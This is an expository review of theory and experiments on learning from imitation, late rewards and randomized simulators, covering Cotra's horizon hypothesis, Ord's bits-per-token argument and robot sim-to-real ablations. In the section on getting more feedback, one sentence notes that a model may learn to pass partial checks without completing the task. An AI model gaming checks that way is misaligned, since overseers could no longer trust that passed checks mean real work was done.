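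Newer work disputes whether imitation needs such correction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, count errors per demonstration instead of per step. They analyse training with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability and is also standard for language models. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and the learner uses one policy throughout the task. Then the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt is at most about

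log(number of candidate policies) / (number of demonstrations)

The number of demonstrations needed does not depend directly on the length of the task. For example, if the only reward is one point for a folded towel, a longer folding task needs more demonstrations only if it requires a more complicated policy. Foster and colleagues also prove that interactive correction can't improve on this result without further assumptions.

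This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's theorem, which takes the error per step as given. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so the error per step can fall as the task gets longer. However, quadratic growth can return when the expert's behaviour varies at random, as it does when a person folds towels.

A language model can choose exactly the word a person chose, but a robot will hardly ever move its gripper to exactly the same position as a person did. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that even in some stable systems, where small disturbances die out by themselves, any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from demonstrations ends up with an error exponentially larger than its training error. If an error grew by 5% a step, one millimetre would become 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

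The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. The expert's corrections for one would destabilize the other, so the learner could be wrong to copy either set. Sending no commands would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. In a computer simulation of such a system, a controller that sent no commands made larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

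This is a worst case, and errors may grow much less in ordinary tasks. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot, which used continuous movements, the loss did not grow with the length of the walk. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways around their result, including more varied demonstrations and action chunking, in which the policy commits to several movements at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that in stable systems, long enough chunks stop the error from growing with the length of the task.

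Almost all leading robot policies use action chunking, but apparently not only for the reason in the theory. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunking with a policy that chose one movement at a time from an outdated camera image. Across 90 simulated tasks, the delayed policy did as well or better, although it made a fresh decision at every step. This seems to be partly because people react late. The demonstrators' movements were easiest to predict from the camera image from ten steps earlier.

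Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, in unstable systems, the errors of any method that learns only from recorded demonstrations grow exponentially in the worst case. This is the most direct theoretical support for the hypothesis, because it means that demonstrations can't replace practice or correction for some physical skills.

### Training in many wrong simulators

Domain randomization varies a simulator's physics or appearance during training so that the policy doesn't depend on one wrong version. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) model the method as a set of *M* simulators that differ in, for instance, friction. One of them matches reality, but the learner doesn't know which. Each training attempt uses a simulator drawn at random, and the learner looks for the policy with the best average score.

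Chen and colleagues measure the difference between this policy's real score and the best achievable real score. They call this the "sim-to-real gap", but it differs from the performance gap defined above. A robot that does nothing would have a large gap by this measure. If each of *H* steps is worth up to one point, the gap can be at most *H*. Randomization can reduce it to roughly √*H* without any real-world practice, or to roughly (log *H*)³ if the simulators are different enough to tell apart.

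Memory makes this possible because the policy can use its first movements to estimate how slippery the towel is and then adjust. Without memory, it would have to use one compromise for all the simulators, and Chen and colleagues' guarantee would no longer hold.

The guarantee also requires the robot to be able to get from any state to any other within a limited average number of steps, *D*. A robot that breaks a glass by dropping it can't return to the state where the glass was whole. If the set of simulators is infinite, training must also have a reasonable chance of drawing one close to reality. When either condition fails, the loss can again grow in proportion to H.

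Even when the conditions hold, the bound may be empty for realistic tasks. Its full form for M simulators is a constant times

D√(M³H log(MH))

With M = 10, D = 10 and a constant of 1, this is below the worst possible loss only if an attempt lasts more than about 1.7 million steps, or over nine hours at 50 steps a second.

Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the best average score. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that policy gradient, a common method of improving a policy in small steps, finds that policy for a sample of randomized linear systems that aren't too different from each other. In a linear system, doubling a push doubles its effect, which isn't true of a towel that sticks and then slips. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) has similar results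 for another method and leaves nonlinear systems to future work. According to *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025), researchers still poorly understand how to choose the range of variation and how wrong a simulator can be.

A simulator too inaccurate to produce a working policy may still be useful. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proposes using it to learn how to explore, then learning the task from real attempts. When a few hidden factors determine what happens next, this can take exponentially fewer real attempts than direct transfer or learning without a simulator.

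### From worst cases to actual domains

These theorems don't predict which domains will stall. A bound of 100 out of 100 means only that the theorem can't rule out complete failure. The examples of severe failure prove that some hard problems exist, but those problems may have little in common with tasks such as folding laundry. Although no simulator is perfect, policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing, as Aljalbout and colleagues note.

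Applying the simulation lemma to a real task requires knowing the simulator's largest error over all states and actions, which is hardly feasible for a task like handling a towel, which can crumple in countless ways. The bounds are also expressed in steps and examples, not months or dollars, so researchers couldn't use them to predict how long a stall should last even if they knew ε precisely.

The mathematics suggests also looking at how easily a learner can recover from a mistake, which is not on Wei's list. This property appears as *u* in the bound for DAgger and as *D* in the bound for domain randomization. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up, but a surgeon can't undo a wrong cut. Two domains with equally slow feedback could therefore progress at quite different speeds.

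## Theory: how much a learner gains from a late reward

Even a perfectly accurate score teaches a learner little if it comes only once, at the end of a long attempt. A language model may write a million tokens on a programming task, fail the tests, and learn only that something in those tokens was wrong.

### Bits per token

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, quantifies this problem in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) by comparing how many bits of information a model can gain per token in two kinds of training. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

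In pre-training, the model predicts the next token of human-written text and then sees the right answer. GPT-4 chooses from about 100,000 tokens, so the answer can carry about 16 bits at first. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the answer carries about 11 bits. Once it has also learned to use the preceding text, it predicts the next token fairly well, and for most of training each answer carries only about 3 bits.

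Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics contest, and a version from May 2025 used about 23,000. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 model wrote around a million tokens per attempt on software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half.

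An attempt yields a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At other success rates *p*, the average information per attempt is the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 10%, this is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per million tokens, 10,000-token attempts | Bits per million tokens, million-token attempts |
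|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 47 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8 | 0.08 |

A million tokens of pre-training text provide about three million bits. When a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, each success provides 6.6 bits because it is so surprising, and each failure provides about 0.01 bits, for an average of 0.08 bits per attempt. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time also gains only 0.08 bits per attempt. Ord notes that this could make it costly to turn a model that usually works into one reliable enough for practical use.

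The gap in the computing required is even wider. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that generating a long attempt takes much more computing than reading a text of the same length.

### How much a bit is worth

These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A model may not absorb the information it receives, so a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. Bits also differ in value. Many of the bits in pre-training describe details such as the exact wording of a hasty internet comment, whereas information about whether the model failed at its task is nearly always useful to it.

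Lei and colleagues' towel-folding robot improved a lot with only a few bits of reward. Over its 1,550 practice attempts, the supervisor's key presses contained at most 1,550 bits, less than 200 bytes, yet the robot went from frequent failures to none with a familiar towel. It also had other information, such as camera images of how the towel behaved, but it learned which movements to repeat from the supervisor's verdicts.

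Some experimental evidence also supports the idea that reinforcement learning adds little information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared training a whole language model with training only a small set of added parameters. For reinforcement learning, training the added parameters worked equally well, even when there were very few of them. The company had expected this from the information argument, since a model that receives few bits needs few parameters to store them.

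Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning improved language models so much because it teaches a narrow skill in depth, while pre-training teaches thousands of subjects at once. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord therefore expects language models to improve mainly on the tasks their developers choose for reinforcement learning, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. If so, late rewards needn't stall progress in a domain where a developer is willing to pay for the training. They would matter more in neglected domains, because general training would no longer reliably improve models there.

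### The horizon length hypothesis

An older argument makes the cost of late feedback part of a forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. The formula is

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

*F* is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per second of experience, and *P* is its number of parameters. *K* and *α* are constants that determine how many training examples a model of that size needs. *H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether one version of the model does better than another. Under the horizon length hypothesis, *H* multiplies everything else, so doubling it doubles the computation needed for training.

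One of Cotra's examples is a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person does. It has 3 billion parameters, performs 10¹¹ operations per second and needs an hour of play to show how well it learns. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, training takes

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

or about $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. With a horizon of one second, it would cost less than $60,000.

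Cotra's median estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI was about 10³¹ operations if the typical horizon was half a minute, 3 × 10³⁴ if it was a long working day, and 10³⁸ if it was a year. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty. The argument for a horizon of years is based on evolution. A model that could transform the economy would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and natural selection may have needed whole generations to separate better learners from worse ones.

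*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) tested how the number of training examples needed depends on the horizon. The learner had to name handwritten digits and received a point immediately for each correct answer. The researchers then made the task artificially harder by having the learner credit each point to its earlier answers as well as the latest one. By varying how far back the credit went, they set the horizon *h* anywhere from 1 to 256 steps.

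Their theory was that the noise in the training signal has two parts:

noise = Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise in the task itself, and Π measures how much noise comes from crediting the wrong answers. The noise from wrong credit disappears at *h* = 1 and grows in proportion to *h* at long horizons. A learner can average out twice as much noise by using twice as many examples, so the number of examples needed should be close to *a* + *bh* for some constants *a* and *b*. The number needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this line closely, though less well at short horizons and for larger networks.

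The fixed part, *a*, makes the number of examples grow more slowly with the horizon than the hypothesis implies. If *a* is 100 times as large as *b*, going from a horizon of 1 step to 100 steps only about doubles the number of examples, instead of multiplying it by 100. The number becomes roughly proportional to the horizon once *bh* is much larger than *a*, and Hilton and colleagues don't know whether any realistic task reaches that point.

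The digit task, however, leaves out much of what makes late rewards difficult. Each digit is independent of the last, so a wrong answer never leads to a worse situation. The learner also doesn't have to explore to find its first success, whereas a robot that has never folded a towel gets the same score for every attempt. A network learning the video game Dota 2 needed about 2,000 times as much training as a network of the same size learning digits with a horizon of 1. The longer horizon may explain part of this difference, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

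*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an essay based on research at Epoch AI, describes the theoretical evidence for the hypothesis as weakly positive and the experimental evidence as inconclusive, and concludes that the hypothesis is too hard to apply for forecasting. Balancing a pole gives feedback in under a second and running a company gives it over months or years, so the horizons could differ by a factor of 100 million. But someone learning to run a company also gets plenty of feedback within a day, and nobody knows how to divide the job into parts with known horizons.

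Experiments can sometimes replace this guesswork. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used small training runs in two game environments to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times as much computation. But for a task like running a company, even the small runs would be expensive.

Cotra's forecast of transformative AI in the 2050s now looks too late to many people, but this isn't much evidence against the horizon length hypothesis. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error mainly to Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when they became about three times as efficient. Using only the estimate based on a human-sized brain and a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

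### Ways to get more feedback

Developers rarely train a model on a long task from scratch with a single score at the end. Most of their alternatives either give the model more information per attempt or let it learn most of the skill on shorter tasks.

Pre-training does the second of these, and also makes the eventual score more informative. If an untrained model succeeded once in a million attempts, each attempt would yield about 0.00002 bits. A pre-trained model that succeeds 10% of the time gets over 20,000 times as much. Cotra's formula gives large sums partly because it assumes that every example has the same horizon. A model can instead learn grammar, facts and programming from next-token prediction, where feedback comes after one token, and need only a few long attempts to learn the rest.

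Cotra illustrates this with a simulated creature that must learn to control its body and then always walk left. Controlling the body is complicated, but the creature gets feedback at every step. It gets feedback on which way to walk only after 10,000 steps, but the rule is simple. If the creature needs a million one-step examples to learn body control and a hundred 10,000-step examples to learn the direction, the average horizon is about 2 steps.

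How far this works depends on how well short skills carry over to long tasks. In another of Cotra's models, horizons range from one second to 32 years, each ten times as long as the last. A fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. In 2020 there was little evidence for choosing between these shares, and the training compute they require differs by a factor of more than 100,000.

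Splitting a task into parts that a program can check gives more information per attempt. Suppose a task has ten parts and a model has an even chance of getting each one right. It completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts, so a single score at the end yields about 0.011 bits. If the model can try each part separately and receive a score for each, it gains up to 10 bits, roughly 900 times as much, for about the same computation.

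Partial checks require someone to know what the right parts are, and a model may learn to pass the checks without completing the task. A finer score for the final result, stored as a 32-bit number, could in principle carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

A written critique can convey more than a numerical reward. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) gave a system written critiques of its earlier failures and reports that it needed less than half as many training steps. Critiques help only if the person or model writing them can tell what went wrong.

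In a curriculum, the learner starts with short or easy versions of a task and moves to longer or harder ones as it improves. This keeps the success rate away from zero, where the learner gains almost nothing from each attempt. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that use software tools and receive one pass-or-fail score at the end of each attempt. It adjusts the length of attempts to the model's competence.

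AlphaZero had another source of feedback. Its search gave the network something to learn from at every move, not just at the end of the game. Cotra proposes doing the same for reasoning. A model would combine many short steps into a careful decision, then learn to reach that decision directly. The short steps must be reliable enough to build on, as they are in Go because of its rules.

People can also reward behaviour before its results appear. Adults praise children for brushing their teeth, so the children don't have to learn from their own cavities. But this works only when people already know which behaviour leads to good results, and in research they often don't.

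These methods may be part of the reason why AI systems kept improving at longer software tasks despite Ord's figures.

### Computing time and calendar time

An attempt at a long project uses a lot of computation but doesn't necessarily take a lot of time. Steve Newman, whom Ord quotes, imagines training a model on month-long projects and remarks that "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." That would be true of a single copy working at human speed, but a model may finish a month of human work much sooner, and a developer can run a thousand copies at once.

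An attempt at a coding task might take ten hours, while a drug trial might last two years. If the coding model writes five million tokens per attempt, at the $15 per million that Erdil and colleagues used, each attempt costs $75.

| | Ten-hour coding task | Two-year drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI system does | Works throughout the attempt | Proposes a drug, then waits |
| Computing cost per attempt | $75 | Possibly less than $75 |
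| Results from 1,000 simultaneous attempts | 1,000 after ten hours | 1,000 after two years |
| Successive rounds of learning in ten years | About 8,800 | 5 |

The last row matters most because the developer can't improve the system and test its new proposals until the first results arrive. Given enough money and patients, a thousand simultaneous trials would produce a thousand results, but every result would concern a drug proposed by the same version of the system. In the earlier DAgger example, the imitator needed about 100 rounds of correction, which would take about six weeks at ten hours a round and 200 years at two years a round.

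Starting a new trial every month would produce a result every month after the first two years. But each result would be for a proposal the system made two years earlier, so the feedback would always apply to an outdated version of the system.

The horizon length hypothesis is about the amount of computation training needs, so it can mislead in cases like this. A two-year horizon would imply an enormous amount of computation if the model had to think for the whole two years. Cotra points out that a model may act only at the beginning and let events take their course, which greatly reduces the computation needed for long-horizon training, but the events still take just as long. Cotra's idea for training over several years of experience was to run the model much faster than real time, so that those years might pass in a few hours. This is possible for proving a theorem or playing in a simulated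 world, but a faster computer doesn't make patients respond to a drug any sooner.

A larger model might learn more from each result, but probably not enough to make up for the long wait between results. Hilton and colleagues estimated from their results on the video game StarPilot that even an infinitely wide network would need about half as many interactions as their largest one to reach the same score. If a similar saving applied to drug trials, a system that needed 20 rounds would need 10, which would still take 20 years.

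An accurate simulator of the human body would remove the delay. Without one, developers can replace the final result with an earlier measurement, such as whether a tumour shrinks within three months. That would allow eight rounds in the time of one, but the earlier measurement may not predict the final result. A drug can shrink a tumour without helping the patient live longer, and a system that learned only from tumour size would not learn to avoid proposing such drugs.

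## Experiments with randomized simulators

Robot simulators are inaccurate, but researchers can change them at will. They can train several policies that differ only in the simulator used, run each on the same robot and count the successes. Most such experiments concern domain randomization.

### The method step by step

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. Their experiment illustrates the usual steps:

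1. Choose which parameters to vary. Peng and colleagues varied 95, including the mass of each part of the arm, the puck's friction, the table's height and the time between commands.
2. Choose a range for each parameter. The real puck weighed about 0.2 kg, and the simulated one anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 kg. Damping in the arm's joints ranged from a fifth of its default value to 20 times that value.
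3. Draw new values at the start of each episode. Most stay fixed until the episode ends, though sensor noise and the time between commands change at every step.
4. Train the policy to get a high average score across all these simulated worlds.
5. Test the policy on the real robot. If it fails, change the parameters or their ranges and train again.

In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

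E_{μ∼ρ}[ J(π, μ) ]

where μ is one set of parameter values, ρ is the distribution that supplies them, and J is the policy's expected score in the resulting world. The real robot appears nowhere in this formula. It affects training only through the researchers' choice of ρ.

Visual randomization varies properties that affect camera images, such as colors, lighting and camera position, while physical randomization varies properties that affect motion, such as mass, friction and motor strength. A robot that relies on cameras may need both.

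### Learning from unrealistic pictures

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used only visual randomization in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained neural networks to locate an object on a table from a single camera image, and every image of the table came from a simulator. Surfaces had random colors, gradients or checker patterns, the positions of the lights and camera varied, and up to ten other objects cluttered the table, with no attempt to make the images look realistic.

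On 480 real webcam images of eight geometric shapes, the networks were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. This was accurate enough for a robot to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes.

Tobin and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 random textures. Without other objects in the training images, the average error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. When the simulated camera did not move, the error for an object on its own rose from 1.3 to 2.0 cm. Leaving out random image noise made almost no difference.

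The effect was even larger for a network that estimated the orientation of a Rubik's cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) report in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* that without randomization, the network's error was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. Random guesses would be off by about 126° on average, so the network did no better than chance on real images. With randomization, its error was 6.5° on simulated images and 7.8° on real ones.

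A small set of real photographs can still train a detector better than a much larger simulated set. *Object Detection Using Sim2Real Domain Randomization for Robotic Applications* (2022) describes an earlier study in which two detection networks scored 70% and 88% after training on 121 real images. The same networks scored 64% and 82% after training on 9,000 simulated ones. Labelling 121 photographs takes little work, so simulation had little benefit in that case.

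Which visual factors matter seems to depend on the system. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Varying the camera position and table height improved real-world success more than varying the background, lighting or clutter, although varying everything worked best. Tobin and colleagues had found only a slight benefit from moving the camera. The results may differ because the newer models usually build on networks already trained on many real images, so unfamiliar colors and lighting affect them less.

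### Pushing a puck and turning a block

Peng and colleagues trained each policy for about 100 million steps, equivalent to some 46 days of continuous pushing, which took eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores. The table converts their published success rates into counts. "Memory" means the policy could use information from earlier in the episode.

| Policy | Successes on the real robot |
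|---|---|
| Memory, everything randomized | 25 of 28 |
| Memory, fixed mass of the arm's parts | 14 of 22 |
| Memory, fixed puck friction | 13 of 27 |
| Memory, fixed time between commands | 5 of 17 |
| Memory, no sensor noise | 3 of 12 |
| No memory, everything randomized | 8 of 12 |
| No memory, nothing randomized | 0 of 10 |

Comparing the last two rows gives the cleanest test of randomization, because neither policy had memory. If randomization made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance in about two of every thousand experiments.

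Timing and sensor noise mattered more than friction, even though pushing depends on friction, so an inaccurate model of contact was only part of the problem. The fully randomized policy also handled an unexpected change, succeeding in 91% of trials after the researchers attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck.

OpenAI tried a much harder task the following year. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block in its palm to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. The researchers had calibrated their simulator, but it still treated the hand as rigid and applied forces directly at the joints, while tendons move the joints of the real hand.

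They trained five policies in different versions of the simulator and ran each ten times on the real hand.

| Training simulator | Median targets reached | Mean | Worst and best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 13 | 18.8 | 1 and 50 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 1 and 45 |
| Fixed physical parameters | 2 | 3.5 | 1 and 7 |
| No added effects | 2 | 3.5 | 0 and 16 |
| Nothing randomized or added | 0 | 1.1 | 0 and 6 |

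The "added effects" were things the simulator left out, such as delays, looseness in the joints and small random pushes. The researchers alternated between the policies during testing so that wear on the hand wouldn't favor one of them. The benefit of physical randomization is clear despite the small number of trials, but the difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Training with sensor noise seemed to matter more when cameras replaced the precise motion-tracking system. Leaving out the noise then lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

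Memory helped here too. Policies without it reached a median of 3.5 targets. After a policy had handled a block in simulation for five seconds, the researchers could predict from its memory, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Chen and colleagues' guarantee depends on this kind of adaptation.

Randomization reduced the performance gap but didn't close it. The best policy reached a median of 50 targets in simulation, the most a trial allowed, and 13 in reality. The hand managed only a few rotations with a sphere, perhaps because the researchers hadn't randomized anything related to rolling.

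### Ranges that widen automatically

Choosing the ranges for the 2018 hand took months of manual adjustment. Akkaya and colleagues automated this step. Their program starts with a single simulated world, set to measurements of the real hand. From time to time it moves one parameter to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. It widens the range by a fixed amount if the average result is above an upper threshold, and narrows it if the average is below a lower one. By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the width of the Rubik's cube from 49 to 66 mm.

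Akkaya and colleagues compared the two approaches on the block task, with equal computing and just under two weeks of training for each.

| Ranges | Mean targets in simulation | Mean targets on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand in 2018 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Widened automatically | 40.5 | 13.3 |

Simulation scores barely predicted which policy would work on the real hand. The comparison is somewhat unfair to manual tuning because OpenAI had modified the hand since 2018 without adjusting the old ranges to match. With more training, automatically widening the ranges raised the mean score on the real hand to 32.

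The Rubik's cube experiment tested how well the hand could carry out moves that ordinary software had worked out. Over several months, the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. In ten trials with the same sequence of moves, the hand completed at least half of the sequence six times and all of it twice.

"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" reports the often-quoted success rates of 60% for a cube that needs 15 face rotations and 20% for one that needs 26, the most any cube can need. Both rates come from a cube with sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the system had only cameras, it completed half the sequence in two of ten trials and never finished it. With only ten trials, two successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

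### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

A simple example shows why the choice of range is difficult. Suppose a two-fingered gripper lifts a 200-gram paper cup. To stop the cup slipping, each finger must press with a force of at least

weight ÷ (2 × friction coefficient)

The real coefficient of friction is 0.5, so the gripper needs about 2 newtons. The cup crumples above 6 newtons. A policy without memory has to apply the same force to every simulated cup.

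| Friction range in training | Force needed to hold every simulated cup | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.6 newtons | The real cup slips |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.5 newtons | The gripper lifts the real cup |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | 9.8 newtons | No single force works for every simulated cup |

With the widest range, the best policy would press with just under 6 newtons and drop the most slippery cups. It would hold the real cup, but with three times the necessary force. If the simulated worlds varied even more, nearly every attempt might fail and teach the learner almost nothing.

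Wide ranges also make training slower. Andrychowicz and colleagues' policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of computing) to learn to turn the block in the basic simulator, and about 100 years (50 hours) to do equally well with everything randomized. Akkaya and colleagues found that training took longer with wider fixed ranges, and they suspect that with enough variation a policy would never learn a difficult task from scratch. Their automatic method avoids this by starting with easy worlds.

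Researchers widely accept that broad randomization ranges produce cautious policies. *FADA* (2026) calls such policies overly conservative, and *Phys2Real* (2025) describes policies that settle on averaged behavior instead of adapting to the specific object. Both descriptions summarize earlier work, so they aren't independent measurements of the effect. There is also no agreed rule for choosing the ranges. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that randomization significantly improved transfer, but its ranges were not extensively tuned, and it leaves open whether narrower or wider ones would do better.

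Widening the ranges of a simulator's parameters can't account for an effect that the simulator leaves out. Aljalbout and colleagues note, for example, that simulators rarely model batteries. Without a battery model, a simulator can't vary how quickly the battery runs down, and a drop in voltage reduces the force that a robot's motors can produce. Random pushes and delays can stand in for some missing effects, but someone has to think of adding them.

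### Measuring the robot or learning its errors

The main alternative is system identification, or measuring the real system and setting the simulator to match. In *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a project on dexterous robot hands, researchers moved each joint back and forth and recorded its response. They repeated the commands in simulation and adjusted each joint's stiffness and damping until the simulated motion matched. *WM-Craftnet* (2026) used a similar procedure on a hand with 22 joints and reports an average difference of less than 0.2° between the simulated and real motions.

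Both projects calibrate the robot first, then randomize around the measured values to cover the remaining error. *AdaDexTrack* uses wider ranges for objects than for the robot, which makes sense because the robot stays the same while the objects change. *VIRAL* (2025) also combined calibration and randomization, on a humanoid robot. The robot's three-fingered hands behaved very differently from their simulated versions until the researchers calibrated them.

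Most recent systems combine the two, so few experiments compare them cleanly. Some recent ablations also test something other than transfer from simulation to reality. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), for example, randomization raised a score from 80.1 to 85.7 when a policy controlled an unfamiliar type of hand, which is a test of transfer between hands.

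A third approach uses recordings of the real robot to learn the simulator's errors. *ASAP* (2025) first trained a humanoid's policy with basic randomization. On the real robot, the policy could follow a recorded human-like motion, but not very well. The researchers used recordings of these attempts to train a second network that corrects the commands sent to the simulated robot. They then continued training the policy in the corrected simulator.

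In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared a learned simulator correction with randomization on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. They recorded 6.5 minutes of walking and trained a network to adjust the simulated robot's joint commands until its movements matched the recording. They then trained new policies for other tasks in the corrected simulator, without randomizing the robot's own properties. They trained the comparison policies in the uncorrected simulator with the usual randomization.

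Across five runs at each of three speeds, the robot ran about as fast with the corrected policy as with the comparison policy, but used 20% less torque, or turning force at the joints. At a commanded speed of 3 metres per second, the comparison policy overheated the motors within seconds, while the corrected policy completed the course. When the robot had to pull on a band with a set force, the correction reduced the average error by 43%. Both methods produced a working jump at first, but after further training for height, the comparison policy failed on landing and the corrected policy still worked.

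A few minutes of real data from one skill therefore seem to have helped with several others. The extra torque also resembles the unnecessarily tight grip in the cup example. But Fey and colleagues added the correction and removed the randomization of the robot's properties at the same time. Two more policies, one with both the correction and the randomization and one with neither, would have separated the effects. The correction also depended on randomization, because the 6.5 minutes of walking data came from a policy that had relied on it to work on the real robot at all.

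### From failed transfers to stalls

These experiments are better evidence of cause than a comparison between Go and robotics, which differ in far more than their simulators. In the 2018 ablation, only the simulator changed, while the hand, the task and the learning method stayed the same. The median rose from 0 to 13, so an overly uniform simulator was one cause of failure on that task. The puck experiment supports the same conclusion with a different robot.

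The results are much weaker evidence about why a whole domain stalls. Researchers chose tasks that a simulator could represent reasonably well, such as moving a puck, a block or a puzzle cube, and none of these founding experiments involved cloth. The 2018 ablation also appears to have used only one trained policy per simulator, so some of the differences could come from luck in training, which more trials of the same policy wouldn't reveal.

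The state of the robot can matter as much as the simulator. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the 2018 policy again on their modified hand, the policy's median fell from 13 targets to 2, about the same drop as removing physical randomization had caused. In *DeXtreme* (2022), grip tape left on a different robot hand from an earlier project added so much friction that a cube stuck to the palm. But the policy did surprisingly well with a worn-out thumb.

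Randomization doesn't remove the need for real feedback either. The 2018 policies were "trained entirely in simulation", but the researchers spent months testing policies on the real hand and adjusting the simulator in response. The people running the learning program still had to wait for slow feedback, even though the program itself didn't. Automatically widening the randomization ranges removed much of that work, but it took months of computing, and the resulting hand could finish a hard scramble in two of ten trials.

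## Which robot skills carry over from simulation

Researchers have trained robots to walk, drones to race and robot hands to turn objects with much the same method, reinforcement learning in a simulator. Some of these skills work almost as well in reality as in simulation, and others fail badly. Comparing them is a rough test of whether simulator quality determines how fast a skill improves.

### Walking

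In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, to walk in simulation. Its legs are stiff and its joints turn on good bearings, so standard physics describes them well. The motors were harder to simulate because each one moves its joint through a spring, and the electronics and software add delays that are nearly impossible to model accurately.

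The researchers compared three simulations of the motors by training a policy with each. In the first, every motor carried out its commands instantly and perfectly. The second used engineers' equations, which the researchers adjusted by hand for more than a week. The third was a neural network that predicted each joint's torque from its recent movements. It was trained on less than four minutes of leg movements, which yielded more than a million measurements because the robot has 12 joints.

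With either of the first two versions, the real robot's limbs shook violently and it fell before completing a step. With the learned version, it walked for five minutes without a failure. At a target speed of 1.6 metres per second, it reached 1.58 in simulation and 1.5 in reality, which was 25% faster than ANYmal's previous record, though other legged robots had already passed 5 metres per second. A separate policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine positions the researchers tried, including one almost upside down.

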